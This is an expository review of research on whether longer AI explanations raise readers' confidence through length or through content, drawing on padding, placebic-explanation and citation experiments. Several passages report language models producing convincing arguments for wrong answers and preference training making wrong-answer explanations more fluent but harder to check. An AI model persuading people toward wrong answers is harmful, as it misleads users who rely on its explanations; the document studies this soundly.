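# Separating length from content in studies of how AI explanations affect readers

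## Why does a gap between long and short explanations not show what length does?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give an explanation of why their answer is right. Many people who ask a chatbot a question cannot check the answer themselves, so they have to judge it mostly by the explanation. Researchers study the explanation's influence by showing people a question, the AI's answer and an explanation, then asking for the probability that the answer is correct. This probability is called *human confidence*. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that human confidence is higher when the explanation is longer.

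Longer explanations usually also contain more content, so a reader who finds one more convincing may be responding to an additional reason rather than to the length. Some researchers try to separate the two influences by changing the length of a text while keeping its substance fixed. Others measure whether the extra text helps readers tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### One answer, three explanations

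In one question that Steyvers and colleagues used, a moving 1.5 kg cart hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, do the carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or linear momentum? GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Here are three of the explanations that went with that answer.

| Words | What the explanation offers in support of "velocity" |
|---|---|
| 8 | A statement that the model is sure |
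| 32 | The same statement; velocity is a vector; collisions conserve velocity (false) |
| 138 | The same statement; a definition of velocity; the carts stick together; total momentum stays constant; the carts differ in mass, so their kinetic energies and momenta differ |

The longer explanations also give more reasons. The longest version states the fact that determines the answer, that carts which stick together must move together, and it rules out the other options. The 32-word version does neither, and it mistakenly says that collisions conserve velocity rather than momentum. A reader who remembers some physics could well trust the long version more because of that mistake alone.

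Detail and tone can change along with length. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) defined detail by the number of cited sources, separate facts and statistics. They varied tone independently, using hedges such as "might" and assertive words such as "clearly". In their experiment with 304 people, both detail and tone mattered, and detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. The three cart explanations open with the same declaration of certainty, which keeps tone roughly constant, but only the long one then uses "therefore", "must" and "thus", which make it read like a derivation.

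A long text also makes it look as if the system has worked the problem through, whether or not it has. And it takes longer to read, perhaps half a minute for 138 words compared with a couple of seconds for eight.

### Length, content and diagnostic information

*Length* means the number of words in an explanation. *Content* means the claims, reasons and evidence it states, however many words they take. *Diagnostic information* is content that differs between correct and wrong answers, so a reader could use it to tell them apart.

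A text can get longer without gaining content if the added words are *padding*, which means they add no new claim, reason or evidence. The 138-word cart explanation states its conclusion four times, and an editor could cut three of these without losing a reason. But adding just three words, "they stick together", would have improved the 32-word version a great deal.

An explanation can also gain content without becoming a better guide to whether the answer is right, because a language model can usually generate an argument for a wrong answer. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports 3,000 human ratings of how plausible 200 answers to commonsense questions were. Ratings changed when readers saw a model's argument for the answer, and when they saw its argument against it. If a model can generate arguments both for and against the same answer, the presence of an argument is poor evidence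 that the answer is right.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had high-school graduates judge an AI's answers to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw only the answer, while others also saw an argument for it. A language model wrote these arguments for both right and wrong answers. Seeing the argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%.

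Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", but the arguments seem to have carried some information about which answers were right. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers grew from about 6 points to 16. The rise for wrong answers is also weak evidence of persuasion, because with 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, it comes to about four judgments.

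*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a score called error verifiability. Raters read the explanation and judge whether the answer is correct. The score is their average success rate, with equal weight given to correct and wrong answers, and to cases that are easy and hard to judge from the answer alone. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect score is 1. Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for most of this work, after checking them against 19 students.

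One of their results shows how content can become less useful for judging answers while the model improves. They studied a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, before and after training on preferences between responses. They looked at its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, focusing on answers that raters had misjudged without an explanation. Raters caught 72% of these errors with explanations from before the training and 60% with explanations from after it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made all explanations more fluent, including those supporting wrong answers.

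### What random assignment leaves open

Randomly assigning readers to long or short explanations is the standard protection against confounding, but it does not separate length from content. It makes the two groups alike on average in knowledge, patience and trust in AI, so a gap in confidence must come from the texts. The long texts still have more reasons, more detail and perhaps a different tone, and the experiment measures the combined effect of length and these other differences.

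A simple causal diagram makes the difficulty plain:

instruction to write more → length and content → human confidence

An instruction to write a longer explanation changes both the word count and the content, and either can affect readers. Randomising the instruction therefore shows only their combined effect. Suppose the long version raises confidence by 10 points. Length may account for all 10 points, or for 1 while the added reasons account for 9. Length could even account for a 15-point rise if the added reasons were so weak that they lowered confidence by 5. The average gap is the same in all three cases, and a larger sample would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

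Political scientists have worked on this problem for years because they often test the effect of a message by varying its wording. In *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, Fong and Grimmer (2023) give an invented example in which negativity in a campaign advertisement lowers voter turnout by 8 percentage points. Attack ads are also less likely to discuss policy, and ads that discuss policy raise turnout. If the ads are assigned at random and the two groups are compared, the apparent drop is 10.7 points, because it includes the effect of less policy discussion as well as the effect of negativity.

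Fong and Grimmer show that a simple comparison isolates the effect of one text feature if the text's other features are either unrelated to it or have no effect on the outcome. For AI explanations, this would mean that long ones contain no more content than short ones, or that content does not affect confidence. Neither is plausible for explanations as models ordinarily write them. Fong and Grimmer also reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading political science journals and found that 66% had designs in which another feature of the text could account for the result.

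Some things that change with length are consequences of it rather than confounders. Adding a hundred words always adds reading time, and the extra length may by itself make an explanation look like more effort went into it. Fong and Grimmer advise against adjusting for consequences of the treatment, and by that rule reading time and apparent effort are part of the effect of length. Reasons and facts are still confounders, because a writer can change them without changing the word count.

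Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that changing one stated fact also changes what people assume about unstated ones. For example, readers who are told that an imaginary country is a democracy become more likely to assume it is in Europe. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to measure the effect of democracy alone. A reader of a long explanation may likewise assume that the model had plenty of information to draw on. But this assumption is part of the effect that a researcher studying length wants to measure, because it is one way for length to work as a *cue*, a surface feature that readers take as a sign of accuracy without assessing the content.

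Statistical adjustment cannot easily separate the effect of length from that of content, as *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) shows. Its 407 participants talked to an AI assistant that argued against experts' advice on a flood-protection budget. The assistant gave everyone the same arguments, but for half the participants it framed them in terms of the person's own job or hobbies. This tailoring added 21 words to answers of about 98 and made them easier to read. When the assistant's tone was neutral, tailoring also made it less persuasive, by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. That effect was no longer statistically significant once Yazan and colleagues adjusted for length. They do not conclude that length was responsible, because length had changed together with the tailoring and the adjustment could not separate them.

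*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) describes overlap, a condition that adjusting for content requires. In a study of length, overlap means having both long and short texts for every kind of content. If every 100-word explanation contains more reasons than every 30-word one, the study has no long and short explanations with the same number of reasons to compare, and regression cannot supply them.

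### Two remedies

A researcher can create the missing cases by padding an explanation, which makes it longer without adding content. If readers prefer the padded version, extra reasons cannot be why. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) padded reviews of scientific papers with repetition and filler, stretching them from an average of 268 words to 755. An earlier survey had found that authors rated longer reviews as somewhat more helpful, and Goldberg and colleagues note that this could be due to better content or mere length.

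Padding isolates length only if it changes nothing else. A rewrite that adds words can also alter the tone or make the text easier to follow, and the gap then still reflects several differences, though fewer than before. Repetition can change how much readers take in, because a reader who missed a reason the first time may catch it the second time. A null result is ambiguous as well, since readers may mark a text down for obvious filler, hiding a preference for length that they would show elsewhere. Padding experiments also measure the effect of adding words without substance, not the share of the gap between ordinary long and short explanations that is due to length.

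The other remedy keeps the texts unchanged and measures *discrimination*, which is how well readers' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The researcher needs questions with known answers, including some that the AI got wrong. If the longer explanations contain diagnostic information that readers can use, confidence should rise more for correct answers than for wrong ones, or fall for the wrong ones. If it rises equally for both, the extra text has made readers more confident but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues used this test.

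When longer explanations raise readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, the added content could still be the cause. Each long explanation might add one plausible reason, and the model might produce such reasons as easily for wrong answers as for right ones. A reader who weighs every reason and never notices the word count would then become more confident in both kinds of answer, and so would a reader who skims and judges by length. Their ratings could be identical, although only the second reader uses length as a cue.

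Flat discrimination may also be due more to the readers than to the text. Only readers who know which quantity a collision conserves can recognize the false claim in the 32-word cart explanation as a warning sign. Improved discrimination is easier to interpret, because readers cannot use word count alone to tell which answers are right when explanations of right and wrong answers are equally long. Even then, length may also have raised confidence in all the answers.

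### What is at stake in cutting words

Developers can shorten explanations with a single instruction, and *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) urges them to treat length as a deliberate design choice. Whether shorter is better depends on why long explanations raise readers' confidence. Cutting words reduces unwarranted confidence and removes nothing useful if readers are responding to length alone, but it may remove evidence if they are responding to the content.

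That evidence is sometimes worth having. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a test with questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Compared with seeing only the AI's answer, reading its explanation raised agreement with correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%. It also raised the rate at which people recovered from the AI's wrong answers, from 27.5% to 47.5%. People still missed more than half of the errors, but removing the explanations to prevent overconfidence would have made them worse at catching mistakes.

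Trimming can also do harm on a smaller scale. Zhu and colleagues had a model simplify the language of explanations of arithmetic answers and remove redundancy. Error verifiability fell by 0.06 to 0.08, from around 0.75, for all three models whose explanations they tested. Some of this drop probably comes from rewriting of any kind, because error verifiability also fell by 0.02 to 0.05 when only the format or the register changed. On harder mathematics problems, the simplified versions did about as well as the originals. The raters were language models, so these results are only weak evidence about human readers.

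If readers are responding to content that persuades them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, shortening explanations may achieve little, since a convincing bad reason can fit in 30 words. The content would need to change instead. Palod and colleagues tried this by giving another group arguments for and against each answer. That group accepted 67.7% of the correct answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones, a wider gap than one-sided arguments produced.

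## Do people judge a text more favourably when it makes the same points in more words?

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) gave undergraduates an editorial promoting a campus policy with either three arguments or nine. They also varied the strength of the arguments and how much the policy mattered to the reader. According to a summary by the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, readers with little at stake found nine arguments more persuasive than three, even when the arguments were weak. For readers with more at stake, the effect of extra arguments depended on how strong the arguments were.

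Going from three arguments to nine increases both the length of the text and the number of reasons it gives. The success of the weak arguments suggests that uninvolved readers did not assess the reasons very carefully. But the number of reasons may have impressed them rather than the number of words, in which case nine one-line reasons would have worked as well as nine paragraphs. Or they may have given each argument a little credit without checking it, which would still be a response to what the text claims.

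The theory that Petty and Cacioppo built around such experiments, set out in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (1986), describes two routes by which a message can change someone's mind. People may think carefully about the merits of the case, or they may rely on a simple cue, such as an attractive speaker. Petty and Cacioppo list the number of arguments as a cue, but they also say that the same variable can work as an argument in some situations and as a cue in others. Pozharliev (2025), in *How Argument Numerosity Shapes Firm-Generated Content Effectiveness*, still says that more arguments may persuade either because they supply more information or because they trigger a rule of thumb that more is better.

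Similar experiments have produced different results on who responds to extra arguments. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) found that six arguments changed opinions more than two among readers who expected to discuss the topic later. These readers' opinions did not depend on how likable the speaker was. They had a reason to think about the arguments, so they were probably responding to the content. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* describes an experiment that compared nine arguments with three. Some of the students had a stake in the issue because they could vote on their final exam questions. The number of arguments had no significant main effect on any measure. Even consistent results from this design would not show what extra words do by themselves. Testing that would require keeping the arguments the same while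 making the wording longer.

### The same three arguments, reworded

In *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) kept the number of arguments at three and varied the number of words used to make them. They expected length to matter most to people who knew little about the topic and so could not test the arguments against their own knowledge.

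To measure knowledge, they gave 120 psychology students two minutes to list facts about preserving the environment and two minutes to list things they had done about it. One or two weeks later, each student read what looked like the transcript of a campus interview. In it, a biology graduate student said he was not strongly in favour of preservation and gave three reasons. The strong version cited sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak version relied on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company, and included the argument that a third world war would leave nobody to enjoy the environment.

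The long arguments averaged about 160 words. The short ones averaged 83 words in the strong set and 71 in the weak set. Wood and colleagues had other students rate both versions to check that only the wording differed, and reported similar ratings for strength and ease of comprehension.

After reading, students gave their own opinion on a 15-point scale. Higher numbers meant less support for preservation, and so more agreement with the speaker. The students also rated his expertise on 15-point scales. The table shows how many points the long wording added to each measure.

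| Knowledge of the topic | Agreement, strong arguments | Agreement, weak arguments | Expertise, strong arguments | Expertise, weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (39 people) | +1.33 | +1.65 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Medium (41 people) | +0.57 | −0.17 | +0.75 | +0.29 |
| High (40 people) | +0.06 | +0.17 | +1.59 | +2.83 |

Students with little knowledge agreed more with the speaker when his arguments were long (F = 6.73, p < .05). Length had no significant effect on opinions in the other two groups. Wood and colleagues had predicted this pattern, but the evidence that the groups differ is thin. The interaction, which tests whether length has a larger effect in one group than in another, was not significant (p < .17), and each combination of knowledge, argument strength and length had only 8 to 14 people. The data are therefore better evidence that length affects readers with little knowledge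 than that it has no effect on the others.

The students also rated how strong, well thought out, convincing and fair the message was. Wood and colleagues combined these ratings into an index of validity. Strong arguments scored far higher on it than weak ones, but length had no significant effect.

Across all groups, students rated the speaker as more expert when his arguments were long (F = 3.79, p = .05). The table gives little support, however, to the idea that length persuades people by making the speaker seem expert. Long wording persuaded the students with little knowledge, although it did not make the speaker seem more expert to them. Those with a lot of knowledge thought the wordier speaker more expert but did not change their opinions. These averages are rough because there were so few people per cell, and Wood and colleagues found no significant interaction for expertise, so the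 mismatch may be partly chance.

The longer wording also added some content. Wood and colleagues say that both versions gave essentially the same information but that the long arguments "contained more detail". Extra detail may matter most to the readers whose opinions moved. One strong argument was that the country needs its own coal and shale oil to depend less on foreign oil. A reader who has followed energy policy can fill in the reasoning from a short version, but other readers may need the long one to see the point. That would produce the same pattern of opinions even if nobody used length as a cue. The pretest is evidence against this explanation, since the two versions were rated similarly easy to understand, but Wood and colleagues do not say whether that held for readers with little knowledge.

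The groups may have responded differently because of how much they cared about the environment rather than how much they knew about it. In pretesting, students who could list more about the environment also tended to care more about it (r = .51). The students with little knowledge may have relied on length because they could not judge the arguments or because they did not care enough to try. Wood and colleagues did check whether the lists simply measured general motivation, and found that how much students could list about another topic, psychological research, did not predict how far their opinions on preservation moved.

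### Padding ten peer reviews

Goldberg and colleagues (*PLOS ONE*, 2025) tried to lengthen peer reviews without adding anything of value. For their trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, they chose ten submitted papers, picked one review of each at random, and expanded it by hand to almost three times its original length on average.

The 458 evaluators had reviewed other papers for the conference or overseen such reviews. Goldberg and colleagues randomly assigned each evaluator to rate either the original or the padded version of one review, so about 23 people rated each version of each review. The researchers also provided the paper under review, and did not tell the evaluators that the experiment was about length.

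On a seven-point scale of overall quality, the padded reviews averaged 4.29 and the originals 3.73. If we pick at random one evaluator who read the padded version of a review and one who read the original of the same review, the probability that the padded version got the higher score is 0.64, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.69). A probability of 0.5 would mean no preference. The interval allows for chance in the choice of evaluators but not in the choice of the ten reviews that the researchers lengthened, so it is probably too narrow for peer reviews in general.

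Padding raised scores by 0.58 points among ordinary reviewers and by 0.39 among the more senior people who oversee them, even though Goldberg and colleagues had matched these evaluators to papers close to their own research. Wood and colleagues expected such knowledge to protect readers from the influence of length. But the evaluators had little reason to take great care, because they were unpaid volunteers and their ratings had no consequences for the reviewers or the papers.

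#### Was the padding really empty?

Goldberg and colleagues lengthened the reviews in four ways:

- They opened each section of the form with a sentence that repeated its heading.
- They repeated the review's summary in other sections.
- They wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, such as the score for soundness, in full sentences.
- They copied the paper's abstract into the review.

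They say they took care not to improve the underlying quality, but they do not report having independent readers check this. They published the original and padded versions of two of the ten reviews, so readers can see what changed in those two.

One of these two reviews covers a paper about training models that still work when the data change. The original summary says the paper proposes a new method, derives an algorithm for it and tests it in experiments. The padded summary adds, from the abstract, that existing methods guard against far too wide a range of possible data. It also says that complex data tend to lie close to a simpler surface, called a manifold, and that the new method uses this.

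An evaluator who had only skimmed the paper would learn from the copied abstract what the method is for, and would find the rest of the review easier to follow. For example, the reviewer's first criticism is that new data may fall outside the manifold built from the training data, which is hard to appreciate without knowing why the method uses a manifold. Someone who had read the paper would learn nothing new from the abstract. It therefore adds content for some readers, but copying it took no effort or judgement, so it is no reason to think the review better.

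Evaluators also scored each review on four criteria, using five-point scales, and these scores give some idea of which additions mattered.

| Criterion | What the form told evaluators to look for | Points added by padding | Probability that the padded version scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Comments on soundness, presentation, contribution, strengths and weaknesses | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness | Suggestions that authors can act on; a polite, unbiased tone | 0.37 | 0.60 |
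| Substantiation | Arguments grounded in the paper or backed by reasoning | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | Detailed comments that are specific to the paper | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The score for understanding rose least. If the copied abstracts had been the main influence, it would probably have risen most, because an abstract is detailed and specific to its paper. Many evaluators may have recognised the abstract or given no credit for it.

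Coverage rose most, perhaps because the evaluators were following instructions. On the form, they had to assess whether the review commented on soundness, presentation and contribution. The published originals give these only as scores at the end, whereas the padded versions also have a sentence stating, for example, that all three are good. Goldberg and colleagues mention in a later summary that evaluators also saw the scores, so this sentence added no information. But someone checking the text against the form would have found more of the required items in the padded version.

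The other two criteria are harder to explain in this way, but padding changed more than length there too. The heading "Cons" became an offer to discuss "what I perceive are the cons", and other criticisms gained an "in my opinion". These changes made the tone more polite, which counted towards constructiveness on the form. Both padded reviews also end with a paragraph that weighs the strengths against the weaknesses and introduces the recommendation with "consequently". The originals list the same strengths and weaknesses but leave readers to connect them to the recommendation. An evaluator could reasonably judge that the padded reviews support their recommendations better.

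The rating form gave "a short and dismissive review" as an example of the lowest level of quality. This may have encouraged evaluators to treat brevity as a fault, although the originals, at 200 to 300 words, were not especially short.

Some of the additions could have lowered scores. In one padded review, a sentence copied from the abstract still refers to "our approach", as if the reviewer had written the paper, and much of the filler is tedious. The gain of 0.56 points is net of any such penalties. It is good evidence that reviewers can earn higher ratings by adding text that took no further thought about the paper, but weaker evidence that length itself raised the ratings, because the padding also made the reviews politer, better signposted and a closer match to the form.

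### Length and irrelevant neuroscience

A third experiment separated length from neuroscience content. It built on a 2008 study in which Weisberg and other colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Some of the explanations included a remark about the brain that did not help explain the finding.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reproduces one of the items, slightly edited. It concerns the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact they know themselves. The good explanation is that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad explanation, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, just restates the finding. The neuroscience versions begin with the statement that brain scans link the effect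 to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which lengthens the good explanation from 29 words to 42.

In the 2008 study, the remarks about the brain made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and to 22 students on a neuroscience course, though not to 48 experts. But the explanations with neuroscience were always longer, so people might have liked the length rather than the neuroscience.

Other researchers had already tried to answer this objection by lengthening the explanations that did not mention the brain. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues, for instance, added irrelevant social psychology to some explanations and found that this did not raise ratings as neuroscience did. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) argued in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* that material from another field might have seemed less relevant than neuroscience and lowered ratings, hiding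 any benefit of the extra length.

Their own first experiment used four of the original items, in which the explanations without neuroscience were short and those with it were long. They kept these versions and also made longer versions of the short explanations, by adding superfluous wording about psychology, and trimmed versions of the long ones, so that both kinds came in both lengths. The participants were undergraduates and online workers. The abstract gives their number as 322, but the groups listed in the method section add up to 381. Each participant saw explanations of only one length, either all with neuroscience or all without it, and rated how satisfying each one was on a scale from −3 to +3.

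Long explanations averaged 0.34 and short ones 0.12. Explanations with neuroscience averaged 0.34 and those without it 0.11. The best-fitting statistical model included separate effects for length and neuroscience, with no sign that one depended on the other. Neuroscience made a difference even when the lengths were equal, which suggests that length was not the whole explanation for the 2008 result.

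The same figures suggest that the objection was partly right. The 2008 study compared long explanations containing neuroscience with short ones lacking it, so the difference in ratings included any effect of length. Here length added 0.22 points and neuroscience 0.23. If the two effects are additive, length would account for about half of the difference between the original versions, at least for these four items.

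Both effects were small compared with that of the explanation's quality. Good explanations averaged 0.58 and bad ones −0.13, a gap about three times as large as the one for length. When Weisberg and colleagues analysed the four items separately, the effect of length was positive for all of them but statistically significant for only one. Women rated long explanations higher than short ones (0.38 against −0.03), while men did not (0.27 against 0.33). Weisberg and colleagues had not expected this difference and could not explain it.

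#### Did only the length change?

The design does deal well with one possible source of bias. Rewriting a text may make it clumsier, and in most padding experiments only the long version is a rewrite. Here the rewritten texts were the long explanations without neuroscience and the short ones with it. If clumsiness lowered each rewritten text's rating by the same number of points, it would lower the averages for long and short explanations about equally, and the comparison of lengths would still be fair.

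A bigger problem is that the added wording may have changed the content as well as the length. Weisberg and colleagues say that this wording referred only to psychological concepts and did not add value to the explanation. But a sentence can add a claim without helping to explain the finding, as the remarks about the brain did. People may have found the added psychology satisfying for the same reason that they liked the irrelevant neuroscience. In that case, part of the apparent effect of length is an effect of irrelevant content.

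The researchers also varied length differently in each half of the experiment. They lengthened the explanations without neuroscience by adding wording about psychology, and shortened those with neuroscience by cutting text. The average of 0.22 points combines the two changes, which may not have affected readers in the same way.

Readers do not always rate the longer version higher. Väth and colleagues used the curse-of-knowledge item in a lecture course for biology and biochemistry students from 2008 to 2022, and collected 887 ratings on a scale from −2 to +2. The good explanation averaged 0.83 on its own and 0.28 with the sentence about the brain in front of it. The sentence made little difference to the bad explanation, which averaged −0.04 without it and 0.07 with it. Any general liking for longer texts was too weak to make up for whatever students disliked about the added sentence. They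 may have recognised it as irrelevant, since they were taking a course on good scientific practice. The results varied a good deal from year to year, and Väth and colleagues did not test them statistically.

### From judging a text to believing an answer

None of these experiments asked people how likely an answer was to be correct. Wood and colleagues measured opinions about environmental preservation, a question with no correct answer. People can come to favour a speaker's position without thinking any of the speaker's claims more likely to be true. The rating of the message's validity is probably the closest in that study to a judgement of correctness, and length had no significant effect on it.

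Goldberg and colleagues asked only how good a peer review was. Readers may want a review to be thorough for its own sake, because a fuller review gives authors more to work with, so they can reasonably rate it higher without being any surer that its verdict is right. To measure something like confidence in an AI's answer, the researchers would have had to ask whether the paper deserved the review's recommendation.

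Satisfaction with an explanation also differs from confidence in the answer. Weisberg and colleagues presented each psychological finding as established, so participants judged how well a text explained something they already had reason to believe. People who read an AI's explanation are unsure whether the answer is correct and use the explanation as evidence for it. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people's satisfaction with an explanation often has little to do with its accuracy. Someone could find a long AI explanation more satisfying than a short one and still think the answer equally likely to be correct.

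These experiments give a reason to expect that length affects confidence, but only a guess at the direction. In all three, longer versions with roughly the same substance did better on at least one measure, even though the readers and the material differed greatly. Goldberg and colleagues connect their result to language models, warning that a bias towards length can make a model look more useful than it is, and cite Steyvers and colleagues.

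We cannot estimate the size of any effect on confidence from these ratings, because half a point on a seven-point quality scale does not convert into percentage points of confidence. A reader who already knows the answer has little use for the explanation, and one who is 95% sure at the start can hardly become more confident. Any effect of length on confidence should therefore be largest among people who cannot judge the answer for themselves. Wood and colleagues' result for students with little knowledge weakly supports this, but the results for the NeurIPS evaluators show that expertise in a field does not remove the effect of length.

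The starting texts also differed. Wood and colleagues roughly doubled the length of arguments that were already complete at 71 to 83 words, and Goldberg and colleagues nearly tripled the length of reviews that already contained all their criticisms. The shortest of the three cart explanations gave no reason. Padding experiments can suggest how readers respond when a model takes 138 words to say what it could have said in 60, but not how they respond when reasons are added to an explanation that had none.

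## What happens when the explanation stays and its content is removed?

A padding experiment adds words to an explanation but keeps its reasons. Other experiments remove the reasons and leave only padding. Researchers call the result a *placebic* explanation, after the placebo pill that looks like medicine but contains no drug.

The design needs three groups of people, who see either no explanation, an empty one or an informative one. If the empty explanation raises trust above the level in the group with no explanation, and by as much as the informative one does, the increase comes from the presence of text. If trust is equal in the empty and informative groups but no higher than in the group with no explanation, explaining had no effect.

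If the empty explanation is much shorter than the informative one, the experiment changes length and content together and can't separate their effects. Comparing an empty explanation with no explanation doesn't isolate length either, because the empty one adds words and also makes it look as if the system has a reason.

### The photocopier experiment

Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, studied 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York. An experimenter asked each of them for permission to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The two reasons are almost the same length, at five and six words.

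When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, 9 of 15 people agreed when given no reason, 14 of 15 when given the empty reason, and 15 of 16 when given the real one. When the experimenter had more pages, 24% agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, compared with 42% for the real reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond automatically to the form of a request when it is minor, but pay attention to its substance when agreeing would inconvenience them.

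The evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, calculated that across both kinds of favour the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, failed to reproduce the result in two similar studies at copying machines, of 42 and 96 people. In another study, fewer people gave way to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". These reasons are nearly equal in length, so people must have taken in what they meant. According to Gelman, Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

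### A diet app with empty reasons

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) applied the design to software. They gave 30 people with a background in IT a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Participants had to plan a diet for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad and offered two alternatives.

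Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten saw explanations of how the app used personal details to work out calories and nutrients, and how certain each recommendation was. The table shows how many people in each group gave each response.

| | No explanations | Empty explanations | Informative explanations |
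|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Of these, agreed strongly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Felt that the explanations made the algorithm easier to understand | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues did not test these differences statistically because the groups were small. The rise in trust from two people to nine is too large to attribute to chance. The difference in salads is less convincing, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

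In English translation, the four empty explanations total 65 words and the four informative ones total 127, so the study tests the presence of an explanation and not its length. Although the informative explanations were longer and had more content, they mainly turned agreement into strong agreement. A five-point scale leaves little room for a larger change.

The empty explanations also contained some information. One told users that they would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason is circular, but the promise of a better result was relevant information because, in the scenario, the mother would rather avoid salad as long as this did not affect the result too much. All four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for her. They may have been responding to the promise rather than to the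 presence of a reason.

### Satisfied but no better informed

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) measured both what people learned from explanations and how much they liked them. Its 189 participants chose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. They practised on ten cases, then took a test on ten new ones without help. After each practice case, everyone saw the best ages and the size of their own errors. A third of the participants also got an empty explanation from an AI agent, and another third got an informative one.

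In one case, the best choice was to wait until 70 to file. The empty explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that this person has a long lifespan, and so should file later to get larger monthly payments. Only the informative explanation contains a rule that readers can apply to the next case.

In the test, participants' choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. The informative group did significantly better than the empty group (p = .0025). Compared with the group that got no explanations, its errors were not significantly smaller (p = .07), but its bonuses for accuracy were significantly larger (p = .04). Yet the two groups that got explanations were about equally satisfied with the agent. Shymanski and colleagues could narrowly rule out a difference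 of half a point or more on a seven-point scale.

The group that got no explanations had no agent to rate, so this result does not show that empty text pleases people. All three groups rated the practice session, and people who got empty explanations were not significantly more satisfied with it than people who got none (p = .61). The same researchers had found a similar pattern with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025). Informative explanations led to better scores than empty ones but not to greater satisfaction, and empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none.

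Shymanski and colleagues do not report matching the Social Security explanations for length. In the three pairs they published, the empty explanations have 14, 33 and 53 words, and their informative counterparts have 16, 19 and 45. If the other pairs are similar, the empty explanations were often longer. Equal satisfaction could then mean that readers cared about neither length nor content, or that extra words made up for the missing substance. The comparison with no explanation again tests the effect of having an explanation, not the effect of its length.

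#### Why satisfaction and performance can diverge

Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. The empty explanations also sounded relevant because they named the factors that matter, such as lifespan and marital status, without indicating whether each one raises or lowers the best age. Readers can recognise a relevant topic at once, but they have to try applying the text to find out whether it taught them a usable rule.

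The participants saw their errors during the test, so they knew how they had done when they filled in the survey afterwards. Those with larger errors were less satisfied with the practice session (r = −0.39) and found the explanations less helpful (r = −0.32). But their satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to their errors (r = −0.07). Two of the three statements used to measure it were about enjoyment, such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", and people can enjoy an agent without learning from it.

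The experiment measured how well people learned to solve the problem, not how well they judged whether an AI was right. The explanations always supported the correct ages, so the results do not show whether empty explanations lead people to accept wrong answers.

### Citations to unrelated pages

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, removed content without changing the visible text. They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers had at most three sentences and zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a number in brackets that people could hover over to see a web address. For some participants, the address came from a web search on the answer. For others, it was a random one from an earlier participant's question.

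Valid and random citations looked identical until someone checked them, so the visible length matched. But the citations added only a few characters to the answer, so this experiment tests the presence of citations, not the length of an explanation.

Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, so there is no evidence that adding citations beyond the first increased trust.

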